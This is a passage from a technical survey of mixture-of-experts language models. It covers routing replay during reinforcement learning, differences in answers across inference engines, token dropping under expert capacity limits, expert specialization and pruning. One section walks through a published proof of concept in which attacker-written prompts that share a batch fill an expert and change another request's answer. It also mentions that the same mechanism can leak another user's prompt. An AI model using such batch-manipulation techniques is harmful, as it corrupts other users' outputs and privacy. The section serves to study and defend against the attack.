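where $\delta_t$ is the relative gap at token $t$. The approximation holds only when the gaps are tiny. For 100 tokens that are all off by 0.1% in the same direction, the product is 1.105 and the sum gives 1.1. If they are all off by 5%, the product is over 130 and the sum gives 6.

These gaps arise because the engines differ and because training often makes several updates from one large set of answers, so the later updates use answers from an older version of the model. Routing makes both problems worse because the engines may select different experts even with the same weights, and each update may change the selection again. Training can also adjust experts that had no part in producing the token.

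Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with and without replay. When they started from a fine-tuned version and used GRPO, a common algorithm, training without replay collapsed after 60 steps, with a best average of 62.2 across four mathematics benchmarks. By then, more than 10% of tokens had a twofold gap between the engines. With replay, GRPO completed all 180 steps and reached 71.8.

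Truncated importance sampling, another correction, reweights each token by its probability ratio and caps the weight. On the fine-tuned model it only delayed the collapse to step 105, but on the base model it completed training and scored 69.2, close to replay's 70.7. These are the best scores from individual training runs, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Flips in expert selection can also occur without damage to the router. In another run, Ma and colleagues froze the router's weights, but training still collapsed at around step 120. They concluded that the collapse involves the model's parameters as a whole. A frozen router can still select different experts in the two engines, because its input differs between them and changes as the rest of the model learns.

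Zheng and colleagues found a more limited role for replay in experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on a sparse model with 30 billion parameters. When they made only one update from each set of answers, the most stable recipe was a basic algorithm with a correction for the probability ratio. When they made several updates from the same answers, they needed both replay and a limit on the size of updates. These results fit Ma and colleagues' result for the base model better than their result for the fine-tuned model, where a similar correction failed even with single updates.

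Replay has since become part of production software. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system for very large sparse models that includes rollout routing replay and keeps expert selection the same during generation and training. RadixArk is concerned that the training software's representation of an answer can drift from what the model generated without causing an error message. Replay slowed training by only 3.45% in tests by Ma and colleagues.

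### What replay may distort

Replay makes the two engines agree by overriding the router, so training improves the model as it behaves with the recorded experts, while a deployed model selects its own. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a bias in the training target and compare two versions of the method. Rollout replay uses the inference engine's selections, which may differ from the training engine's, so it can bias even the first update. An older version records the training engine's selections before the first update and reuses them for later ones. This leaves the first update unbiased but doesn't correct the disagreement between engines.

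Jin and colleagues make the objection more specific by pointing out that an expert learns from a token only if the layer runs that expert on it. If the current router would select an expert that the inference engine did not, replay prevents that expert from learning from the token. They propose leaving the router alone and dropping the 8% of answers on which the two engines disagree most. To measure disagreement, they count how often each engine used each expert over an answer and compare the two sets of counts layer by layer. Because the counts cover the whole answer, opposite differences on separate tokens can cancel out.

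They tested the filter on Qwen3-30B-A3B, always in combination with truncated importance sampling. When training used answers from older versions of the model, the combination beat replay by 4.5 points on average across two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It beat truncated importance sampling alone by 5.5 points, so the filter does seem to help. The comparison with replay is less informative because the replay runs had no such sampling correction. With a single update per set of answers, adding the filter to the sampling correction raised scores on two benchmarks and lowered them on two others.

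### What changes when users switch engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether the choice of inference engine changes a model's answers. They ran identical weights on five engines and on the Transformers library as a reference. They set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time so that other users' requests could not affect the results. They ran each configuration with 12 random seeds.

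Two of the five models are 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, a size that Alibaba released only in sparse form. The table shows the difference, in points, between each model's highest and lowest scores across the engines. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, GPQA difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench programming tasks.

| Model | Type | GSM8K | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
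| Qwen3 4B | Dense | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Dense | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 30B | Sparse | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | Sparse | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 |

The sparse models were no more sensitive to the engine than the dense ones. The largest difference, 16.6 points, was in a dense model. Qwen3's sparse 30B model varied 1.2 points more than its dense 4B model on GPQA, which is about two of the benchmark's 198 questions. The sparse model varied less on the other two benchmarks.

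The largest differences came from the Ollama engine's prompt handling and default settings, not from rounding. Ollama inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, even when Pape and colleagues supplied the full prompt. Removing it raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also penalizes repeated words by default, and turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 11.7 points. Such settings would affect a sparse model even without any difference in routing.

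Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the settings. On GPQA, turning off prefix caching in Ollama changed the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.5 points. So did changing how LMDeploy breaks ties between tokens with equal scores. Pape and colleagues traced these causes only in dense models. In a sparse model, rounding differences of this kind could also change which experts the router selects, but their experiments did not track this.

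Sparse models may also be less stable across repeated runs within one engine. At temperature zero, the random seed should make no difference. In vLLM, however, GPQA scores varied across the 12 seeds by ±1.44 points for the sparse Qwen3 30B and ±2.56 for its Thinking version, compared with ±0.55 for the dense Qwen3 4B and zero for the dense DeepSeek model. In SGLang and Ollama, both sparse models got the same score every time. Something in vLLM must have varied between runs and affected the sparse models more. Their routers may have amplified small rounding differences, or vLLM may run experts with less repeatable kernels. With so few models, the gap between sparse and dense could also be chance.

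Pape and colleagues ran every model in FP16, which keeps more significant digits than bfloat16, the number format common in deployment. The extra digits make rounding differences smaller and probably make flips rarer, so sparse models might vary more between engines on a server that uses bfloat16.

Verma changed only the attention software inside a single engine, and the generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Dense and sparse models both use attention, so a result like this doesn't require a router.

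Commercial services add more possible causes of differing answers. Pape and colleagues counted 51 platforms that run models for customers and 28 services that pass requests on to other providers. These services may update the model, retry a failed request or switch providers without telling the user. If two vendors give different answers from the same sparse model, expert flips have very likely occurred, but any of these changes could also have contributed to the difference. To isolate the effect of the flips, an engineer would have to record the expert choices in one vendor's engine and replay them in the other's.

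Even published papers often don't name the engine. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers whose authors had run language models themselves and released no code, and only 36% named the software.

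## When an expert is full: dropped tokens and other users' requests

Some systems limit how many tokens each expert may process in a batch, called the expert capacity, and skip the expert's computation for any tokens beyond that limit. This is token dropping, and which tokens are dropped can depend on what other users sent at the same moment. A token can be dropped even when the router scored that expert far above the others, whereas rounding can change a token's experts only when two scores are nearly tied. Dense models have no equivalent, because every token goes through the same feed-forward block, which has no capacity limit.

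### How many places an expert has

Engineers usually set the capacity as a multiple of an even share:

$$\text{capacity} = \text{capacity factor} \times \frac{\text{tokens} \times k}{\text{experts}}$$

The fraction is the number of tokens each expert would receive if the router spread them evenly, and the capacity factor sets how much slack to allow.

Suppose a batch contains 64 tokens and each selects two of eight experts. That makes 128 selections, so a capacity factor of 1 gives each expert 16 places. If 20 tokens select the same expert, the expert can't process 4 of them. A capacity factor of 1.25 makes room for all 20. But it gives every expert 20 places, so the layer reserves 160 places for 128 selections, and at least 32 stay empty.

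The limit comes from hardware and software constraints. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) explains that systems at the time computed all the experts in one batched matrix multiplication, which requires every expert to have the same number of tokens. The software therefore dropped tokens from busy experts and padded the others with blanks. Compilers for Google's TPUs also needed to know the size of every array in advance.

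A token can't select the same expert twice, so no expert can receive more tokens than the batch contains. Capacity reaches that number when the capacity factor equals the number of experts divided by $k$, and at or above that factor no token can be dropped. The required factor is 4 in the example, 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 56 for Kimi K3, so guaranteeing that no token is dropped wastes more space in sparser models.

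A smaller factor may be unsafe even if training has balanced the router. In *RankLane*, Ni, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B on text from eight sources, including maths problems, news articles and code. An even share of a 128-token chunk would be 8 tokens per expert, but in one case one expert received 127. The busiest experts also changed with the kind of text, so engineers can't solve the problem by permanently giving a few popular experts more room.

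### What a dropped token loses

A dropped token stays in the text and keeps everything that earlier layers contributed, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received (the residual connection). If only one of the token's selected experts is full, the others still run, as do any shared experts. In a layer that selects one expert per token and has no shared experts, a dropped token passes through the feed-forward step unchanged.

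In the earlier four-expert example, the layer selected experts 1 and 2 and its output was 1.538. If expert 2 is full and the layer leaves the remaining weight unchanged, the output is 0.731. If expert 1 is full instead, the output is 0.807. Unlike a flip at a near tie, a drop can remove the expert with the largest weight.

The share of tokens dropped is a poor measure of the damage, because dropping many small expert contributions can do less harm than dropping a few large ones. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) treats a drop as a switch to an imaginary expert that always outputs zero. On this view, the damage is the size of the missing expert's output multiplied by the weight it would have had.

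Some systems send the token to another expert that has room. This helps less than one might expect, because experts are poor copies of each other. Suppose expert $v$ takes the place of expert $u$ and inherits its weight. The substitution beats simply leaving $u$ out only if

$$2\,\langle E_u(x), E_v(x)\rangle > \|E_v(x)\|^2$$

For outputs of equal size, this requires a cosine similarity above one half, where 1 means the outputs point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) measured the similarity between experts selected for the same token in three sparse models and found an average magnitude of only about 0.04. In its tests, substitution did worse than dropping.

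### How one request comes to depend on another

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes a common way of filling the experts' places. The software goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to its first-choice expert if that expert has a place left. It then does the same for the second choices.

Suppose two requests of two tokens each arrive together, all four tokens have the same first-choice expert, and each expert has two places. The first request takes both places, and the second request's tokens lose that expert. In a batch with a different request, the second request might have kept its expert and received a different answer. The first request is safer, but its tokens can still lose their second choices, because all first choices in the batch are assigned before any second choices.

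A system can instead keep the tokens with the highest router scores. The order of the requests then no longer affects which tokens an expert drops, but their contents still do, because the expert drops a token whenever enough tokens from other requests score higher.

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, with each expert taking a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens, so every expert is exactly full. Some tokens may then go to several experts and others to none. This works poorly for ordinary language models because the selection compares each token with later ones, which don't exist yet when the model is writing. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert-choice routing to models that fill in many positions of a text at once. In one version, an average of 8% of tokens per layer got no routed expert. In the first layer,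 the share ranged from 20% to 32% across the versions tested. Shared experts still processed these tokens.

### What dropping cost during training

Most of the early evidence about dropping concerns training. Gale and colleagues trained small language models on 10 billion tokens of text, with 64 experts per layer and one expert running per token. With a capacity factor of 1, the sparse design lowered the validation loss (the prediction error on text held back from training) by 0.15. A version that never dropped tokens lowered it by 0.26, enough to beat a dense model of the next size up. Dropping therefore eliminated more than 40% of the gain. But these models dropped tokens during training, so we can't infer from them what happens when a server starts dropping tokens from a finished model.

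Enlarging every expert's capacity to avoid dropping tokens more than doubled the arithmetic in the MoE layers. Gale and colleagues' alternative was dropless computation, in which software divides the work into small blocks of fixed size and gives each expert as many blocks as its tokens need. No tokens are dropped, and the hardware still works on regular shapes.

In the image models that Puigcerver and colleagues studied, when capacity had no slack, about 15% of tokens typically went unprocessed with 16 to 32 experts. With hundreds of experts, the figure rose to about 25% when tokens chose experts, and to more than 40–50% in some layers when experts chose tokens. Letting experts choose gave better results despite dropping more tokens, because a place that one token lost went to another instead of staying empty. These rates don't carry over to language models, which process different data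 and usually send each token to several experts.

### A demonstration that one prompt can change another's answer

Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether someone could deliberately exploit the competition for places. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which selects two of eight experts per layer. Its standard implementation has no capacity limit, so they added one, allowing each expert at most 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch, a capacity factor of about 1.6.

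The target prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and shared its batch with seven other prompts. Hayes and colleagues assumed that an attacker writes all seven, can always get them into the same batch as the target, can put the target last, and can see the model's raw scores. Under these conditions, the other prompts changed the model's most likely answer from "2" to "1". Only one of the target's tokens had been using the expert that filled up, but losing that place, together with the routing changes this caused in later layers, was enough to change the answer.

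The answer was already easy to change because the model gave "2" a probability of only 25.9%, compared with about 20% for "1". It was probably this unsure because it was a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also tried the same seven prompts with two other sums and changed the answer to one of them, which they call anecdotal evidence that the effect transfers.

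The attack failed when the target came first in the batch, when the capacity factor was 2 or higher, and on the standard Mixtral, which has no capacity limit. Randomizing the order of the requests also stopped it, but Hayes and colleagues warn that only removing the limit or setting it to the full batch size guarantees protection. They describe the work as a proof of concept in a toy setting and leave open whether the attack is a practical risk.

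Later research found that competition for space in an expert can also leak another user's prompt, under similarly strong assumptions about what the attacker controls.

The same mechanism could change answers without an attacker, because ordinary traffic can also fill an expert, especially if many users send similar text. The researchers searched for a harmful combination instead of sampling normal requests, so their demonstration doesn't show how often ordinary traffic would fill an expert or how often that would change an answer.

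### Bringing dropping back for speed

Dropless computation avoids this problem but can be slow, because when the experts sit on different GPUs, the layer has to wait for the busiest expert. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that the busiest expert in OLMoE could receive more than seven times the average load, so they tried dropping tokens in already trained models to save time.

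The table shows OLMoE's average score on eight benchmarks under three rules for choosing which tokens to drop. Without a limit, the model scored 64.0.

| Capacity factor | Drop the latest tokens | Drop at random | Drop the lowest router scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| 1.0 | 51.8 | 53.1 | 61.1 |

At a capacity factor of 1.5, dropping the tokens that came last lowered performance by 8.9 points, while dropping the lowest-scoring tokens lowered it by only 0.9 and made the MoE layers about 30% faster. Filling an expert's places in order of arrival, as in the DeepMind demonstration, therefore lowers quality even without an attack.

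He and colleagues then used the score-based rule on four models tuned for chat or instructions and averaged the results over nine benchmarks, including the GSM8K maths problems.

| Model | Capacity factor | Average, no limit | Average, dropping | GSM8K, no limit | GSM8K, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-Instruct | 2.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat | 1.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
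| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 2.0 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 62.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 |

Average scores fell by about a point or less, but GSM8K scores fell by 2.7 points in OLMoE and 3.7 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These losses may be larger because a maths problem takes a chain of steps, which gives an early error more chances to spread, while most of the other benchmarks are multiple choice. But Mixtral and the Qwen model lost almost nothing on GSM8K, so this isn't a general rule.

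OLMoE also shows why the drop rate is misleading. Removing 12% of the selections, all from overloaded experts, lowered performance by 1.2 points. Skipping the least busy tenth of the experts removed only 2% of the selections but lowered performance by 3.0 points.

In a refined version, tokens can also use experts with spare room on the same GPU. This recovered most of the loss. Mixtral ran 1.85 times as fast and scored 74.5, slightly above its score without a limit, although DeepSeek-V2-Lite was still 2.3 points down on GSM8K. The gain doesn't contradict Abbasi and colleagues' result on substitution, because they gave the substitute the missing expert's weight, whereas here each extra expert gets the weight the router gave it for that token.

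On a newer Qwen3 model, the refined version still lost 1.7 points when each expert had its own limit. Applying the limit to each GPU's combined load instead reduced the loss to 0.8 points, with a 1.31x speedup.

Even with the score-based rule, the tokens that a server drops from one request depend on the rest of the batch. The average scores don't show how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses can cancel out, as they did with prefix caching.

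### Sharing experts across a batch

Other methods for speeding up sparse models also make one request's output depend on the others in its batch, even when no expert is full. A model generating text spends much of its time loading expert weights from memory. Each request needs only a few experts, but these differ between requests. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens used 62% of all the experts and a batch of 64 used 95%. Loading fewer experts for the whole batch saves time, but some tokens then go without experts the router selected for them.

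*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) limits the harm by first giving each token a small set of its preferred experts, whatever else is in the batch. The token can then also use experts that the server has already loaded for other requests. Other users' requests therefore determine only which extra experts a token gets.

Abbasi and colleagues' system, BASE, sets a fixed number of experts for the whole batch. It predicts how much removing each expert would change the layer's output and loads the experts whose removal would change it most across all the tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a generous limit on the number of experts made generation 60% faster and kept the average score within 0.4 points of the normal model's. Tight limits were far more damaging for some earlier methods, two of which averaged 43.0 and 37.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 82.5 for the normal model.

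With all these methods, an unusual request could get worse results than the average scores suggest, because the server is less likely to load an expert that only one user's tokens need. The published scores come from batches of benchmark questions, which probably resemble each other more than real requests do.

### Which deployed systems drop tokens

According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model drops no tokens during training or when serving users. DeepSeek handles busy experts by running extra copies of them. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes a setup in which text generation runs on 320 GPUs, where 256 hold one routed expert each and the other 64 hold copies of the busiest experts. The system recalculates this arrangement about every ten minutes. If demand shifts faster than that, users will probably experience a delay.

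V4 very probably doesn't drop tokens either, though this is an inference. DeepSeek keeps V3's settings wherever its V4 report doesn't specify a change. V4's batch-invariant kernels are further evidence, because dropping tokens by position would make a token's output depend on its place in the batch.

Other open models seem to follow the same practice. Mixtral's standard implementation has no capacity limit, and dropless serving is common among existing models, according to He and colleagues. A year earlier, Hayes and colleagues had asserted that many sparse models were trained and deployed with the batch-dependent routing they attacked, but they named no deployed service that used it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) covers NVIDIA's training software, where dropless computation is the default and a capacity limit is optional, but inference engines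 may not share these defaults.

Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment was already evidence against token dropping in vLLM. The test was demanding because identical prompts send their tokens to identical experts, so a batch of copies is close to the worst case for a capacity limit. LMSYS's tests of SGLang used only dense models, so they provide no similar evidence about that engine.

Capacity limits are harder to avoid on chips that fix the size of every calculation in advance. For one such chip, Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, Ni and colleagues wrote software that sorts the experts by current load and gives the busiest ones the most capacity. If an expert still overflows, the software processes that piece of the prompt again with full capacity, so no token loses an expert. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, reading the prompt was 1.27 to 4.18 times as fast as with the standard method, which reserves full capacity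 for every expert. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) also uses fixed capacities, on Apple's own chips. On a personal device, a prompt usually doesn't compete with other users' requests, but a long one could still overfill an expert with its own tokens.

For open models on ordinary GPU servers, the risk that another user's request will take a token's place at an expert is probably small. Answers at temperature zero can still vary because of numerical batch effects, which don't require a capacity limit. The risk is harder to judge for closed services, because their operators rarely disclose how they route tokens. It depends more on the serving software than on the model, since the same Mixtral weights were vulnerable with a limit of 38 tokens and safe without one.

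An operator could check for the problem by turning on batch-invariant kernels and comparing a prompt's token probabilities when it runs alone and in a crowded batch. Any difference would point to competition for experts or to kernels that aren't fully batch-invariant, and the operator could tell which by logging the experts used for each token. Customers of a hosted service normally can't run this test because they don't control the rest of the batch.

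## What experts specialize in, and what is lost when they are removed

Skipping an expert for one token usually does little harm. Removing it from the model could do much more harm, depending on what the expert does, and researchers disagree about what experts do. Some think experts divide the work by subject, so that one handles biology and another handles code. Others think the router mostly responds to the token itself, so a comma would go to the same experts in a poem as in a contract. A more recent view is that each expert performs a narrow operation, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX.

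What experts specialize in affects what kind of failure to expect. If one expert held most of a model's knowledge of chemistry, a fault in that expert could ruin the model's answers about chemistry without affecting its answers about history. A dense model has no ready-made part like this, so sparse models would then fail differently from dense ones.

### Measuring specialization by subject

OLMoE's developers measured domain specialization as the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to a given expert:

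$$\text{specialization}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D}$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$, and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those tokens routed to expert $E_i$. The result is meaningful only relative to even routing. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so even routing would give every expert 12.5% of a domain's tokens. Mixtral selects 2 of 8, so the even share is 25%. A value of 30% is therefore more than twice the even share in OLMoE but only slightly above it in Mixtral.

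An expert can have a high specialization for one domain and still process mostly tokens from another. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 tokens from scientific papers and 9,000 from news. An expert that processes 900 of the paper tokens and 1,800 of the news tokens has a specialization of 90% for papers and 20% for news, but two thirds of the tokens it processes come from news.

### Early evidence from Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE

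Early results favoured the view that experts specialize in tokens rather than topics. In 2024, Mixtral's developers found only weak topic patterns in its routing. The OpenMoE team found that routing in its early open model, which had 32 experts per sparse layer, depended heavily on token identity.

OLMoE showed much stronger domain patterns later that year. One expert in its first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, while general web text spread much more evenly over the experts. When OLMoE's developers applied the same measure to Mixtral, each expert received close to 25% of the tokens in every domain and layer they examined.

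The OLMoE paper suggests that the difference arose because Mixtral was upcycled from a dense model, meaning that its developers copied the dense model's feed-forward block into every expert and then continued training. Mixtral's experts would then have started out identical and might never have diverged much, whereas OLMoE's experts started from different random values. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data and number of experts. Mixtral has only eight experts in each layer, so each has to handle a wide range of text however training begins.

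OLMoE's developers also measured which tokens went to which expert. In one middle layer, a single expert was the top choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 90% of those of "God". Another expert mostly handled words for relatives, such as "daughter" and "husband", and was also among the most active on books. Books contain more of these words than scientific papers do, so the expert could look like a specialist in books only because it responds to words for relatives. Measuring domain specialization alone can't show whether an expert responds to a domain or to words that are common in it.

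### Experts that perform narrow operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to describe what individual experts do. They examined every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they looked for the passages in which it changed a token's vector most. They measured this change as the router's weight times the size of the expert's output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, because a selected expert can output almost nothing.

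A language model then read the 20 passages with the strongest effects, along with the words the expert was promoting, and wrote a one-sentence description. To test the description, a second model used it to try to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

| Expert | What it appears to do |
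|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Completes chemical and biological terms |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continues patents and legal documents |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX brackets |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Continues text about Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

The patent expert is close to a subject specialist. The LaTeX expert performs only one operation within a single domain. Herbst and colleagues argue that this second pattern is more typical, and that the subject and token views each describe part of it.

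Descriptions of an expert's specialty, such as closing LaTeX brackets, probably fit the tokens that activate it most strongly better than the other tokens it processes. With even routing, each OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, and far fewer than that involve closing LaTeX brackets.

The researchers then wrote new sentences to test 30 of the OLMoE descriptions. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". The router consistently selected each expert on the sentences written for it, which is the useful evidence from this test. In most cases the expert was also the strongest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so reaching the top eight requires little more than being selected. On sentences written for other experts, the router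 left the expert out in 80% of cases, but routing tokens evenly across all experts would leave it out 87.5% of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also sorted the vocabulary into groups, ranging from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with narrow groups, which suggests that experts there specialize in narrow operations rather than broad subjects. Narrower groups will almost always show some increase because they expose differences that broad ones average out, so only the size of the increase counts as evidence.

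A separate comparison with dense models used simple classifiers, trained to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of code, from the activity of a few neurons (units in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block). A single neuron was often enough in sparse models, while dense models with similar active parameter counts needed more. OLMoE also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

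This suggests that sparse models organize information more neatly. However, the researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave sparse models many more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. And neater internal organization doesn't necessarily lead to different mistakes.

### The same token in different subjects

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization among the neurons inside experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output over a sample of text $D$:

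$$I_i^e(D) = \Bigl(\sum_{t \in D} \bigl[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\bigr]^2\Bigr)^{1/2} \lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

Here $p^e(t)$ is the router's weight for expert $e$ on token $t$, or zero if the layer doesn't select that expert. The neuron's activation is $a_i^e(t)$, and $w_i^e$ is the parameters that carry it into the expert's output.

The researchers ran six sparse models on nine kinds of text, including chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. For each kind, they took the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons on average, depending on the model. Different kinds of text shared only 15% to 24%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance.

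The neurons specific to one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts made up about 16% of a layer and received 40% of the routing for their own kind of text and 14% for other kinds. The routing was therefore clearly selective, but the same experts also processed other kinds of text.

Differences in vocabulary could produce part of this pattern. To test this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement using only tokens that occurred in every sample. For OLMoE, only eight distinct tokens qualified, and they made up about 11% of the text. They were probably mostly punctuation and similar tokens, because they had to appear in Chinese prose, English prose and code.

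| Shared top neurons in OLMoE | All tokens | Tokens found in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text | 74.33% | 85.66% |
| Different kinds of text | 23.68% | 48.24% |
| Difference, in points | 50.65 | 37.42 |

With the tokens held fixed, the overlap between different kinds of text doubled, so token identity matters. But about 74% of the original difference remained, so the model still used different neurons for the same token depending on the kind of text around it. In the other five models, 83% to 91% of the difference remained.

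Eight tokens are weak evidence for a general conclusion, and "kind of text" includes format as well as subject. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Some apparent specialization in medicine or maths may therefore be specialization in a question format.

Different subjects can also use different neurons inside the same expert. Zhou and colleagues calculated how large the overlap could be if each expert ranked its neurons the same way for every kind of text. For OLMoE the limit was about 40%, compared with the 24% they observed. An expert that receives an even mix of text may therefore still contain specialized parts. This could also be true of Mixtral, despite its weak routing patterns, but Mixtral was not among the six models.

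### Why a busy expert may not be needed

How often the router selects an expert for a subject doesn't show whether removing that expert would hurt the model's performance on the subject. Even if the expert is selected often, its output may be tiny, or other experts may do enough of the same work. An expert that the router rarely selects may still be essential for the few tokens it processes.

An expert's function can also change while its traffic stays nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through training and picked out 240 cases in which at most 5% of a layer's routing had moved between experts but the ranking of its neurons had changed noticeably. The same pattern appeared in 209 of these cases on a separate sample of text.

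The difference matters when engineers prune a model, which means deleting parts of it to save memory. Suppose they must remove one of two experts:

| Expert | Times selected | Average contribution | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 5.0 | 50 |

Ranking by frequency or by total contribution would remove B. Ranking by average contribution would remove A. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, chose the average for their pruning method, REAP:

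$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert$$

The sum runs over $X_j$, the tokens for which the layer selects expert $j$, so selecting an expert more often does not in itself raise its score. But a large contribution isn't necessarily useful. The most direct way to find out whether a model needs an expert is to remove that expert and test the model again.

Removing an expert causes the router to use the next-best one instead, and every later layer receives an input that it didn't encounter in training. A drop in performance therefore reflects both the loss of the expert and the effects of these changes.

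### Three experts out of 6,144

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that removing a handful of experts, which they call super experts, can ruin a model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts across all its layers, and removing three of them made it produce repetitive, uninformative text. The table shows how removing super experts affected three models' average scores over nine benchmarks and their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

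| Model | Experts removed | Average before | Average after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 37.8 | 9.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 24.3 |

Removing the same number of experts at random changed the averages by less than 0.2 points. Removing selected experts had a more extreme effect on DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. After it lost ten of its 15,677 experts, its score on 500 maths problems fell from 97.6% to 4%, and it solved none of the competition maths or programming problems.

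Su and colleagues found these experts while looking for the source of massive activations, which are a few entries in a token's vector that can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in each of three consecutive early layers builds up these activations, and they persist through nearly all the later layers.

Massive activations create attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Removing the super experts eliminated these activations, and the sinks collapsed. This disrupted how the later layers distribute attention over the whole text, which explains why so few experts can affect everything the model writes.

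The same super experts appeared whether the test text was web pages, encyclopedia articles, Chinese exam questions, maths problems or code, so they are not subject specialists. They also stayed the same after further training turned a base model into a chat model. Their essential work is on the sink tokens, and a text contains few of those, so counting how often the router selects these experts could badly underestimate their importance.

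Massive activations and attention sinks are general features of transformers, including dense ones. A dense model would presumably also fail without the parameters that produce them. In a sparse model, those parameters sit in a few separate experts that a careless pruning method could delete.

### Removing half the experts

REAP's results seem to show the opposite. Lasby and colleagues, at the AI chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary, removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 and report that performance on code generation fell by no more than 2%. This pruning reduces a model's total parameters but leaves its active parameters unchanged.

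Earlier researchers had often preferred to merge similar experts rather than delete any, partly because merging did better on multiple-choice tests. Lasby and colleagues found that pruning did better when the model had to write code, solve maths problems or produce creative text. They trace this to the router's loss of control over the merged experts. Let $r$ be expert $i$'s share of the weight that the router gives to the pair $i$ and $j$. If merging fixes that share at $\alpha$, the error on a token is

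$$(g_i + g_j)\,|r - \alpha|\,\lVert E_i(x) - E_j(x)\rVert$$

Suppose the router gives one expert in a pair 90% of the pair's weight on half the tokens and 10% on the rest. Merging the pair fixes that share, and even the best fixed share, 50%, is off by 40 percentage points on every token. Pruning causes errors only on tokens that would have used the deleted expert, and the router can still adjust the weights of the others. This analysis is an approximation because it treats merging as averaging the experts' outputs, while in practice engineers average their parameters.

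### How both results can be true

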